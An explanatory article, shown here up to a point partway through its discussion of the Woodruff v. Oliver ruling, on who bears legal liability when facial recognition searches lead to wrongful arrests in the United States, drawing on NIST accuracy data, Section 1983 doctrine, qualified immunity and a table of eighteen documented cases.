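# Who Is Held Liable When Automated Tools Contribute to Wrongful Arrests

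## How does a software match become an arrest, and what does the law ask afterwards?

Police use facial recognition software to put a name to a face recorded on camera. The software compares the face with a database of known faces, often from arrest or driver's license photos, and returns a candidate list of faces ranked by similarity. Police departments that use the software generally call a name from this list an investigative lead, which officers may follow up but may not treat as an identification.

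Officers have arrested and jailed people after a facial recognition search matched the wrong person. Some of those people sued, and American courts have had to decide who, if anyone, owes them money. The possible defendants include the officer who asked for the warrant, the city that employs the officer, the business that supplied the video or the match, the company that made the software, and the prosecutor and judge who approved the arrest. The law applies a different test to almost every one of them.

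### From a video still to an arrest

Porcha Woodruff's arrest in Detroit in February 2023 is unusually easy to follow because nearly everyone involved is named in the record of her lawsuit. The facts appear in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ended her suit by ruling for the investigating officer.

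On January 29, 2023, a man reported that an armed robber had taken his car, after he had spent part of the day with a woman he did not know. The next day a woman returned his stolen phone to a gas station. LaShauntia Oliver, the officer in charge of the case, watched footage from the station's own surveillance camera and chose images of the woman. On February 1 she sent them to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit with a request for a search. The image used in the search was poor because the woman was looking to the side and wore a hat that hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

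An investigator in the unit ran the search on February 2, and it returned 73 candidates. Two other parties made the search possible without ever hearing of the case: the vendor, which makes or licenses the software, and the system operator, the agency or business that runs the software and its database. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Woodruff, describes the database as a statewide collection of arrest photographs from all but three Michigan counties. Several years earlier, it had held more than five million of them.

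The investigator then narrowed the 73 faces to one, Woodruff's. A crime analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it, but the court found no evidence in the record of how the investigator chose Woodruff. A detective who receives only the name cannot tell how many of the other candidates looked just as much like the suspect.

On February 3 a second detective assembled a photo lineup, a set of photographs from which a witness is asked to pick the offender. It included a 2015 mug shot of Woodruff, although the search had returned a more recent picture of her. The victim picked Woodruff while Oliver was present. Building a lineup around a computer's closest look-alike adds a risk, because the witness may choose the face that most resembles the offender. If no witness saw the offender, an officer may instead compare the candidate's photograph with the video still.

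Oliver wrote the request for an arrest warrant on February 4. A police captain approved it, a Wayne County assistant prosecutor authorized it, and a magistrate signed the warrant. Most of the later litigation concerns the warrant affidavit, the sworn statement an officer gives a judge to obtain an arrest warrant.

On February 16 the department's Fugitive Apprehension Team, which makes felony arrests once a warrant exists, arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. When Oliver saw her at the detention center, she realized at once that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video, but she testified that she could not simply disregard a valid warrant. The criminal case was dismissed on March 7.

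Besides the arresting team, eight people working in government contributed to this arrest, as did a gas station, a software company and a database operator. Woodruff sued two defendants, Oliver and the City of Detroit, and the city left the case by agreement in November 2024.

### Why a search returns innocent faces

The software converts the image of the unknown person, known as the probe, into a template, which is a string of numbers that describes the face. It does the same for every photograph in the database. It then compares the probe's template with each stored one, gives each pair a similarity score, and sorts the results from highest to lowest.

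A high score does not mean a high chance of guilt, because the scores are not probabilities of a match, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) by NIST, the US standards institute, which tests algorithms that developers submit to it. Each developer picks its own scale. Some run from 0 to 1, others from 300 to 10,000, and a developer's scale may change between versions.

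The results of a face search depend on how the operator has set the system. Some systems return only faces that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false candidates but misses more true ones. Police systems have historically used no threshold and returned a fixed number of faces, say the 50 most similar, whatever their scores. The list will often include the offender if they are in the database, but if they are not, the system still returns 50 faces, all of them wrong. NIST puts the false positive rate of such a search at 100% and notes that it takes a human investigation to clear the people on the list.

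The woman on the Detroit video may never have been arrested in Michigan, in which case none of the 73 candidates could have been her.

A threshold helps, but an operator can lower it. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, gives an example in his talk *Face Recognition* using the product of Clearview AI, a US company that sells face searches to police. A search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The user can then lower the threshold to 42, which returns two leads, and a person must check each one.

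Database size matters too. Here is an illustrative example, with round numbers that describe no particular product. Suppose a database holds one million faces, and the software wrongly scores two different people above the threshold once in every 100,000 comparisons. That figure is the false match rate, and 1 in 100,000 sounds very good. But one search makes a million comparisons:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

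Each search of a database of about one million faces produces about ten false candidates on average. If the offender is in the database, the list will also include the right face, for a total of about eleven. Otherwise every face on the list will be wrong. At the same false match rate, a database of five million faces would produce about 50 false candidates.

NIST gives the chance that a search returns at least one false candidate as 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate and N is the number of faces in the database. In the example, that chance is more than 99.99%. Reducing it to 1% would require a false match rate of about 1 in 100 million. The formula fits most search algorithms, which make N separate comparisons. A sizeable minority work differently, and some of those keep false alarms roughly level as the database grows, so an operator has to test the actual product.

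False match rates also differ between groups of people, often by a lot. NIST's December 2025 slides report results for one algorithm that compared good frontal portraits at a single fixed threshold. It falsely matched two Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons, two Kenyan women aged 20 or under in about 1 in 200, and two Nigerian women over 65 in about 1 in 72.

Searches show the same pattern. NIST runs its test searches against border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people and uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. In one result highlighted in its slides, searches for East Asian women returned false candidates about 200 times as often as searches for European women. In another, searches for West African women returned them about 19 times as often. For a different algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. Part of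 the gap arises because NIST's test set has more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which creates more chances for a false match. When NIST adjusts for this, West African women still have a false match rate about 4 times that of European women on one algorithm and about 60 times on another. On the second algorithm, their rate is 125 times that of European men.

These differences matter for the lawsuits because the makeup of an arrest database also affects who is falsely matched. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the software confuses women with each other 100 times as often as men. Searches for people who are not on file return a false candidate about 20% of the time for women and under 1% of the time for men. The ACLU argues that arrest databases overrepresent people of color because of past policing,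 which would also make false matches more likely for them.

The role of image quality is less clear. Facial recognition is now very accurate on good portraits. In 2019, NIST reported that the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about one in a thousand searches of 12 million people. In at least 5% of images, however, the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones. According to Grother's summary for 2026, a search with a leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. He lists twins, covered faces and demographic differences among the exceptions.

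Those conditions are demanding. Grother expects the software to work when the head is turned no more than about 5 degrees to either side. Age also matters. In searches made ten years after the stored photograph was taken, a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5% of people photographed as young teenage girls and 22.3% of those photographed as young teenage boys.

Poor images affect missed matches, which let offenders go, differently from false matches, which can put innocent people in jail. NIST's running summary of such results, *FRTE Demographics*, describes missed matches as strongly dependent on image quality. The evidence on false matches is less settled. Grother shows that a tiny face image, 32 pixels by 24, can produce a high score against the wrong person, and that false matches rise as the head turns away from the camera. According to NIST's 2025 slides, poor photographs may widen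 or narrow demographic gaps, depending on the algorithm. NIST also says it does not have images with every kind of defect, so its error rates for portraits cannot simply be applied to a frame from a gas station camera.

When the offender is not in the database of a system that always returns candidates, the software's false alarm rate is 100%, and the remaining safeguard is the person who reviews the list. People are bad at comparing strangers' faces. The ACLU cites research in which both trained and untrained operators had trouble, with an average error rate of about 50% in deciding which face on a candidate list matched the probe. It also points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output over one's own judgment. Grother, who has no stake in the lawsuit, agrees that algorithms are far better than people at matching unfamiliar faces. He thinks people may still be better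 at ruling someone out, by spotting a small feature that appears in only one of the photographs. That is arguably the more useful skill here, but a reviewer who is looking for a match may never use it.

### What the injured person must prove

None of this makes an arrest unlawful by itself. Police can lawfully arrest an innocent person if they have probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, requires more than mere suspicion but less than prima facie proof, which is enough evidence to support a verdict if the other side doesn't rebut it. Proving that the police arrested the wrong person is therefore not enough to show that the arrest was unlawful.

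Wrongful arrest cases usually reach federal court under Section 1983, the US statute that lets people sue state and local officials for violating constitutional rights. The person suing must identify the right and show that the defendant violated it while acting "under color of" state law, meaning with authority the state gave them. In these cases the right is the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable seizure. Plaintiffs commonly add claims under state law, which have their own rules.

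**False arrest** is a claim that a person was seized without probable cause. An officer who led the investigation and wrote the affidavit can be liable even if someone else made the arrest. A warrant is a harder obstacle for the plaintiff. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in Woodruff's case that a warrant that is valid on its face and approved by a magistrate is generally a complete defense. A plaintiff can attack the warrant in two ways.

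She can argue that the affidavit, as written, did not establish probable cause. In deciding this, the judge considers only what is within "the four corners of the affidavit", so showing that another day of detective work would have cleared her does not help.

Or she can argue that the affidavit misled the magistrate. She must prove that, more likely than not, the officer deliberately, or with reckless disregard for the truth, made a false statement or left out a fact. She must also prove that the false statement or omission was material, meaning that an accurate affidavit would not have established probable cause. To decide this, the judge strikes the false statements, adds the missing facts, and asks whether the corrected affidavit still establishes probable cause.

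Suppose an affidavit reports that a witness picked the suspect from a lineup but omits that the witness had first picked someone else. The judge adds the omitted fact and reads the affidavit again. If it still supports probable cause, the claim fails. If it does not, the plaintiff must still show that the officer knew of the first choice and left it out deliberately or recklessly, not just carelessly. An officer who never learned how a search narrowed 73 faces to one will be hard to accuse of hiding it, so the long chain of actors has some legal importance.

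**Malicious prosecution** is a claim that a criminal case was brought or continued without probable cause. False arrest deals with detention without legal process, and malicious prosecution with legal process that should never have started. In the Sixth Circuit the plaintiff must prove that:

- the defendant made, influenced or took part in the decision to prosecute;
- there was no probable cause for the prosecution;
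- the plaintiff lost liberty as a result, beyond the initial arrest;
- the criminal case ended in the plaintiff's favor.

To meet the influence requirement, an officer must have aided the decision, for example by knowingly putting false information in a file that would foreseeably sway the prosecutor. Passive participation is not enough. Despite its name, the federal claim does not require malice, but Michigan's version requires that the defendant acted out of malice or for some purpose other than bringing the offender to justice. Michigan courts have allowed a jury to infer malice from the lack of probable cause, though the Sixth Circuit has objected that this would merge two requirements into one.

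Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a city owes damages under Section 1983 only if its own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation, not merely because it employs the officer who did wrong. Plaintiffs often sue a city and individual police officers together. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, describes a man's suit against the city, its police chief and a detective. Kamani (2026), in *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, describes a separate suit by a man who shares Officer Oliver's surname. The defendants in that suit argued that he had failed to prove any departmental custom, policy, practice or procedure that caused a violation. They withdrew their motion in March 2024 and the case settled, so no judge ruled on the argument.

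### Immunity and the stages of a lawsuit

Qualified immunity also protects individual officials from damages. To overcome it, the plaintiff must persuade the judge that the official violated a constitutional right and that the right was clearly established at the time.

New technology makes the requirement of clearly established law harder to meet. The plaintiff does not need an identical earlier case, but existing precedent must have put the matter "beyond debate". In the Sixth Circuit, that usually takes a case with facts similar enough to have warned the officer. Judges make an exception for rare, obvious violations but are reluctant to use it. The Ninth Circuit's *Qualified Immunity*, a commentary for trial judges in the western states, includes a case that shows how strict the rule can be. Property owners accused police in Fresno, California, of stealing property they had seized under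 a warrant. The appeals court held in 2019 that the officers should have known theft was wrong, but it let them keep their immunity because no precedent had clearly established that the theft violated the Fourth Amendment.

Judges may decide whether the law was clearly established before deciding whether the conduct was lawful. If they find that it wasn't clearly established, they can dismiss the case without reaching the second question, which leaves the law no clearer for later officers or the people who sue them. In a 2025 case about an Oregon prosecutor who looked through a woman's phone data without a warrant or her consent, the Ninth Circuit held that the search was unconstitutional before granting immunity. It said it wanted "to lay down a marker for future cases." The ACLU asked the judge in Woodruff's case to follow the same order and decide on probable cause before immunity.

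Immunity protects officials doing public work. The Ninth Circuit denied it to an off-duty police officer working in uniform as a private security guard, even though he may have been acting under color of state law. The distinction between public and private work could matter when a store's guard acts on a software match.

A defendant can try to end a suit at several points before a jury hears it, and the plaintiff must show more at each successive point.

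| Stage | What the judge considers | What the injured person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | The complaint, with its factual allegations taken as true | Allege facts that would make out every part of the claim |
| Summary judgment | Testimony, documents and other evidence, read in the plaintiff's favor | Point to evidence on which a reasonable jury could find for her |
| Trial | The evidence that both sides present | Persuade the jury that each part of the claim is more likely true than not |

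A motion to dismiss comes early, often before the plaintiff has seen any police records. If she survives it, the case moves to discovery, where each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. When a facial recognition search led to the arrest, discovery may be her first chance to learn how many candidates the search returned, who chose among them and what the detective was told. A motion for summary judgment usually follows. The judge then asks whether there is a genuine dispute about any fact that matters, without weighing the evidence. Allegations that were enough to survive the motion to dismiss now need evidence to support them.

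Qualified immunity can end a suit at any of these stages, and the Ninth Circuit notes a trend toward resolving the question before trial whenever possible. If disputed facts send the case to a jury, the jury decides what happened, and the judge then decides whether the law was clearly established. Few plaintiffs in facial recognition cases have come close to a jury trial. When the ACLU filed its brief in December 2024, the other suits it listed had either settled after discovery or not yet reached discovery.

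## Which wrongful arrests are documented, and what went wrong?

Reporters and lawyers have documented at least eighteen cases, including Woodruff's, in which police in the United States arrested the wrong person after a facial recognition search.

Fourteen of the names come from a list that Yu and Wessler published in April 2026 for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil liberties group that represents several of the people on it. Four more belong beside them:

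- Jason Vernau, a Miami entrepreneur whose case first appeared in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), an investigation of police practice. The software identified him correctly, so he falls outside the ACLU's count.
- Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for check fraud. His suit against the detective survived a motion to dismiss in November 2026, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).
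- Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Florida.
- A father in Jacksonville, Florida, whom reporters call Nick.

The table lists the eighteen in order of arrest, except for Nick, whose arrest date is not public. A dash means none of the accounts named here covers the point.

| Person | Place and date of arrest | The search and the checks | Time in jail, and any lawsuit |
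|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey, February 2019 | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results | Sued; settled for $300,000 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, July 2019 | Photo lineup | Sued; settled |
| Robert Williams | Detroit, January 2020 | A state examiner chose his face; photo lineup | Sued; settled for $300,000 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Lawton, Oklahoma, on Maryland warrants, June 2021 | An unknown member of an investigators' email list ran the search; detectives compared photos | Six months; complaints to three police departments |
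| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis, August 2021 | A transit police detective ran the search; photo lineup | 16 months; sued in January 2025 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland, March 2022 | A probation officer confirmed the match under police pressure | Case dismissed |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant, November 2022 | Apparently no check on whether he had been in Louisiana | Nearly a week; sued; settled for $200,000 |
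| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | A police investigator chose her from 73 faces; photo lineup | Sued; lost |
| Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada, September 2023 | A casino's system produced the match | Sued |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky, 2024 | Allegedly nothing beyond the match | Sued; case continuing |
| Jason Vernau | Miami, July 2024 | Right man, wrong video clip; no check of his bank records | Three days; case dropped |
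| Robert Dillon | Florida, on a Jacksonville Beach warrant, August 2024 | A sheriff's investigator ran the search; photo lineup | Sued in June 2026 |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix, October 2024 | — | — |
| Trevis Williams | New York City, April 2025 | Police overlooked a large difference in height and weight | — |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, on a North Dakota warrant, July 2025 | Apparently no check on whether she had been in North Dakota | Six months; suing for $10 million |
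| Beau Burgess | Orlando, August 2025 | The search reportedly used a Florida sheriff's shared system | — |
| Jalil Richardson | North Carolina, on a Jacksonville warrant, early 2026 | A deputy ran the search; two witnesses picked him | 86 days; charges dropped |
| "Nick" | Jacksonville, Florida | A deputy relied on the match without a full investigation | Cost him $45,000 |

At least ten of the eighteen sued. Parks, Oliver, Robert Williams and Reid settled, and Woodruff lost. Biometric Update reported that Reid's $200,000 came from a Louisiana police department. Lipps is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Kimberlee Williams's lawyers instead sent administrative complaints to three Maryland departments in April 2026, asking for public apologies and new rules, according to ACLU's *Kimberlee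 Williams Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

Of the eight wrongly arrested people the Washington Post knew of in January 2025, seven were Black and one, Vernau, was white. Yu and Wessler say most of the people on their longer list are Black, though it now includes several white people. That fits the higher false match rates that NIST measured for some groups, but eighteen cases that came to light by chance cannot show how large the effect is.

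### Gatlin, Sawyer and the more recent arrests

The Washington Post reconstructed Christopher Gatlin's case from court records and police video. In late 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis. Feldman suffered a brain injury and told police he remembered almost nothing. Months later, Matthew Shute, a transit police detective, uploaded a still from a blurry video to a regional system of more than 250,000 mug shots. A hood and a surgical mask hid much of the attacker's face. The system's user manual calls for high-quality images, but the search returned several names. Shute built a case against one of them, Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent tie to the scene.

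In August 2021 officers showed Feldman photographs of six men. He put Gatlin's on the discard pile and pointed to someone else, saying "I want to say it's him." The detectives did not immediately accept that choice, and moments later Feldman took Gatlin's photograph back, unsure which of the two men it was. A detective asked him to think about complexion, hair and clothing, and then to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman chose Gatlin, and the detective had him circle the photograph and sign it.

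Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint six days later. They wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified", without explaining how or mentioning the other man. Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 cash bond. He spent 16 months in jail, in part because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. His lawyers obtained the video of the lineup only after an officer mentioned it in a deposition. In February 2024 a judge watched it and immediately barred the identification from trial, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. When asked in court, Shute said the lineup was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. Gatlin sued the agencies and officers in January 2025 for unspecified damages.

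Alonzo Sawyer's case also depended on a witness. Maryland transit police arrested him for an assault on a bus driver, which he says took place while he was at his sister-in-law's house. Officers had pressed a probation officer into confirming that Sawyer was the attacker. Sawyer's wife confronted the probation officer, who apologized and retracted the statement. The state's attorney for Baltimore County later said that police should never have arrested him. The Washington Post, which interviewed Sawyer, reports no lawsuit.

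Less is public about three of the others. Yu and Wessler give only a place and a month for Javier Lorenzano-Nunez. For Trevis Williams, they add that he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for, but they do not say whether he sued. Beau Burgess faced fraud and theft charges in Orlando after a search on a grainy surveillance photograph, according to *New federal lawsuit cites WESH 2 reporting on wrongful arrest* (2026), the campaign site Ban the Cams' summary of local television reporting. The news site Common Dreams reports that the search used FACES, a system that the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, also runs for other agencies. Dillon is suing that office, and his complaint cites the reporting on Burgess, but neither site mentions a suit by Burgess.

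Jalil Richardson's case began when a man in Jacksonville paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket parking lot, then learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. The seller had shown him a fake Georgia identity card. A deputy used software to compare the card and surveillance video with stored faces, and it matched Richardson "with 85 percent accuracy", according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. The figure is probably a similarity score, not the probability that the match was correct.

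Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, and his time cards showed him at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026) reports that Richardson spent 33 days in a North Carolina jail and another 53 in Florida before prosecutors dropped the charges. He lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

A Jacksonville deputy arrested Nick, a 38-year-old father of two young children, in an online child-sex sting for crimes he did not commit. The arrest cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time, Payne (2026) reported in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Florida prosecutors keep a "Brady List" of officers whose honesty a defense lawyer could attack in court, but they left the deputy off it. Their spokesman told Webster-Bass (2026), in *She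 fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, that officers generally go on the list for offenses such as dishonesty, "not for mistakes." The same distinction between dishonesty and mistakes would be an obstacle for a plaintiff who has to prove a deliberate or reckless falsehood.

### The same mistakes, again and again

In at least seven of the ACLU's fourteen cases, police put the software's candidate into a photo lineup and a witness picked that person. According to the ACLU of Florida, the lineups in the Woodruff, Oliver and Robert Williams cases followed the usual arrangement of the match plus five photographs of other people, known as fillers. All three witnesses chose the match. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Washington Post about witnesses shown such a close look-alike.

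In other cases, an officer only compared two photographs. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail because Maryland detectives thought she resembled a woman on a bank's camera. Yu and Wessler give no total for this error, but it also appears in the police records behind the Washington Post's findings, which Online Journalism Awards summarizes in *Arrested by AI*. Automation bias is a risk in such comparisons. In a 2012 experiment cited by the Post, fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the wrong print topped a computer's list. Some officers made no judgment of their own. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

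Police also overlooked physical differences between the people they arrested and the perpetrators. Michael Oliver had full sleeves of tattoos, Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was much bigger than the perpetrator. These differences are easier to see than differences in facial features, and detectives can check them without forensic testing.

Police paid as little attention to suspects' locations. Yu and Wessler name four people whom police arrested for crimes far from home, apparently without asking whether they had been in the area: Kimberlee Williams, Reid, Dillon and Lipps. Richardson is a fifth such case. Kimberlee Williams had made location-tagged social media posts from Oklahoma around the time of the Maryland thefts.

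The Washington Post found that police failed to check alibis in six of its eight cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical traits in three and ignored contrary evidence in two, according to Fortune (2025). Witness statements were a problem in six, a figure quoted in *Arrested by AI* (2025), a Slashdot reader discussion of the Post's story. The ACLU's list includes seven of the same eight people, so its counts overlap with the Post's and can't be added to them.

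Fortune argued that institutions, rather than the companies that build the tools, were to blame in these cases. Vernau's arrest supports that view. A bank investigator sent Miami police a clip of him cashing a legitimate $1,500 check on the day someone else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000. The search correctly named the man in the clip, so even a perfect algorithm would not have prevented the mistake. Police arrested him without checking the time stamp or his accounts.

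Without a search, detectives in Maryland would have had no reason to consider a grandmother in Oklahoma. A false match makes suspects of people with no connection to the crime, who have no reason to remember where they were that day. Gatlin thinks he was at home with his family, but police first approached him eight months after the assault and he could not prove it. A wrong match and a weak investigation both contributed to most of these arrests, so each possible defendant can blame another.

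### How little a lineup adds

A witness's pick is weak evidence after a facial recognition search. Suppose the match has a 10% chance of being right, which is roughly a reviewer's chance of choosing correctly at random from eleven faces that include the offender's. Suppose also that a witness picks the suspect 80% of the time when he is the offender, and 60% of the time when he is an innocent look-alike. These rates are invented, but the second is high because the software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the offender. Under these assumptions, the witness's pick raises the chance that the suspect is the offender from 10% to only about 13%.

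Take 1,000 such cases. In 100 of them the suspect is the offender, and the witness picks him in 80. In the other 900 the suspect is innocent, and the witness picks him in 540. That makes 620 picks, of which 80 are right:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 13%

The witness has moved the chance of guilt from 10% to 13%.

Now suppose that police found the suspect in some way that had nothing to do with his face, such as a tip about his car. If he is innocent, he should look no more like the offender than the five fillers do. A witness who always picked somebody would then choose him one time in six, or in 150 of the 900 cases:

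(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1/6) = 0.08 / 0.23 ≈ 35%

The witness is equally likely to recognize a guilty suspect in both examples. The pick is far more informative in one only because the witness is less likely to pick an innocent suspect. A better search would not fix the lineup. If the match had a 50% chance of being right, a pick at the look-alike rates would raise that chance only to about 57%.

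A second witness does not help much at the look-alike rates. Two picks would raise the 10% to about 16%, even if the witnesses decided separately. If the suspect had been found some other way, two picks would raise it to about 72%. In Richardson's case, the State Attorney's Office in Florida told Action News Jax that an 85% match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause.

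Judges do not attach a percentage to probable cause, so none of these figures shows that an arrest was unlawful. They do show that investigators build probable cause in a circular way. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that an officer who offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause would be sent out of his office. Biometric Update, which quoted him, notes that a lineup is also generally sufficient only alongside other evidence. When investigators use both, each seems to corroborate the other, but both rest on the same resemblance between the suspect and the perpetrator.

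Evidence that doesn't depend on the face works much better. Suppose police check where the suspect was, and one innocent look-alike in a hundred was in the right city that day. All 100 guilty suspects pass this check, along with 9 of the 900 innocent ones, so a suspect who passes has about a 92% chance of being the offender. The other 891 are cleared before anyone asks for a warrant. The check is less useful when the database is local and most people in it live nearby, as in Detroit. It would probably have cleared Richardson, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams.

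Real lineups are more complicated than this invented example. Witnesses often pick nobody, and a witness who knows the offender, or who described a scar before any search took place, can add a lot of evidence. Feldman's memory was so poor that his pick was probably weaker evidence than the one in the example.

### Why nobody knows the true number

Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021 but became publicly known as a facial recognition case only in 2026. Such delays are not unusual. The Washington Post counted eight cases in January 2025, and at least five of the ten people added since had already been arrested by then.

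Most police departments do not have to report that they use the software, and few keep records of its use. At the time of the newspaper's investigation, only seven states had laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose a search. An accused person may therefore read that a witness or an officer "identified" them and never learn that the software matched them first. According to Yu and Wessler, police in Maryland concealed the search from the court when they applied for a warrant against Kimberlee Williams.

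Reporters have tried to fill the gap with public records requests. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years, from departments in 15 states. Hundreds of people had been arrested after a facial recognition search, and many never knew about the search.

Reporters for the 2025 investigation identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 were not detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated the match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

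That is nearly two-thirds of the departments with usable records, not of arrests, and a single such arrest put a department in the group. The 23 may not be typical, either, because a department that keeps detailed records and hands them over may well be more careful than one that does neither. Clearview AI, just one vendor, has told potential investors that 3,100 US departments use its product.

Some records are held by a different agency from the one that made the arrest. Police in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans by asking neighboring departments to run searches for them, according to the Online Journalism Awards summary. Courts can also order records erased. A judge ordered Nick's case expunged, which would protect an innocent man but also remove evidence of the police error. At least one police report survived, according to Payne. The public count includes only people whose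 innocence became known, so an innocent person who took a plea deal to get out of jail would be recorded as a successful case.

### The police case for the tool

Police departments say facial recognition has given them leads in cases they could not otherwise solve. Federal investigators used it after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and more than 1,200 convictions followed. They also gathered suspects' phone location data and social media posts, the Washington Post notes, so the investigation supports using a match as a lead and then looking for other evidence. After Richardson's release, Jacksonville's sheriff's office similarly called the software "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams.

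Defenders of the tool can also point out that few errors have surfaced. Eight wrongful arrests were known nationwide by January 2025, compared with more than 1,000 investigations in the records of 15 states alone, a rate of less than one per hundred. The real number of searches is certainly far higher, which would lower that rate. But the real number of wrongful arrests is also higher, for the reasons above, and nobody can say which figure is further off. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Washington Post that no one had independently tested the technology's accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

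A fairer test would compare these searches with what detectives did before. Witnesses were already picking innocent people out of lineups. The National Registry of Exonerations, an academic database, lists 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness identification, more than a quarter of the total. If software gives police better starting points than tips and hunches do, it could reduce wrongful arrests overall even while causing some. No study of police work cited by either side measures whether it does, and the lineup arithmetic suggests that the benefit depends on what officers do after the match.

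Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration of a match, according to records obtained by the Washington Post. The local prosecutor defended the practice, saying that officers must be allowed "to use common sense and available methods". By January 2025, one case had ended in a guilty plea to theft and three were pending. The newspaper did not name the people involved, so Osorio may or may not be among them. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Osorio later in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

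## When is the investigating officer liable?

Porcha Woodruff lost her suit in Michigan against the detective who sought her arrest warrant. Fifteen months later, a judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio proceed with his suit against the detective who sought a warrant for his arrest. Both judges applied the law of the same appeals court, the Sixth Circuit.

Under that law, an investigating officer can owe damages if she asked for a warrant on evidence that any competent officer would have known was too weak, or if she misled the magistrate deliberately or recklessly, not just carelessly. Whether an unverified software match makes her liable depends on what other evidence she had and what she told the magistrate about the match.

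### Woodruff v. Oliver

LaShauntia Oliver, the Detroit detective, had evidence beyond a facial match. The carjacking victim had spent hours with the woman he accused. In a second interview, he gave her name as Trinidad, said they had stopped at the same gas station earlier that evening, and said he would recognize her. Oliver obtained video of that visit, which showed the woman and an unknown man pulling at the victim as he sat in the driver's seat. Police also found the stolen car and arrested the man driving it. The driver looked at a picture of the woman and called her Trinidad Trinity, a Facebook friend, though he soon said he did not remember her last name. When the victim picked Woodruff's photograph, Oliver asked if he was sure, and he said yes.

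Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ended the suit on August 5, 2025, without a trial. She rejected Oliver's first argument, that an officer cannot be liable for an arrest that another team carried out. Oliver was sufficiently involved because she had led the investigation, written the affidavit and submitted the request. The precedent Oliver cited concerned an officer who had done little more than give grand jury testimony that nobody called false. If Levy had accepted the argument, any department with a separate arrest team could have shielded its detectives from false arrest claims.

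Oliver did better on the warrant itself. Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, argued that Oliver could have driven fifteen minutes to Woodruff's house and seen that she was eight months pregnant. Levy answered that a court reviewing a warrant looks only at the affidavit, and that Land had not explained why the affidavit was insufficient. Land had also quoted what he thought was a Sixth Circuit holding that probable cause is missing when minimal further investigation would have cleared the suspect. The quotation came from the Sixth Circuit's description of one party's argument, and that party was quoting the Eighth Circuit.

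In the Eighth Circuit case, an officer made the arrest despite knowing of plainly exculpatory evidence. Land did not claim that Oliver had done so. He also cited no law that obliges a detective who knows of nothing in the suspect's favor to look for it. Levy pointed to a 1999 Sixth Circuit decision, *Ahlers v. Schebil*, that weighs against such a duty. Under *Ahlers*, an officer may generally rely on an eyewitness unless there is an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken.

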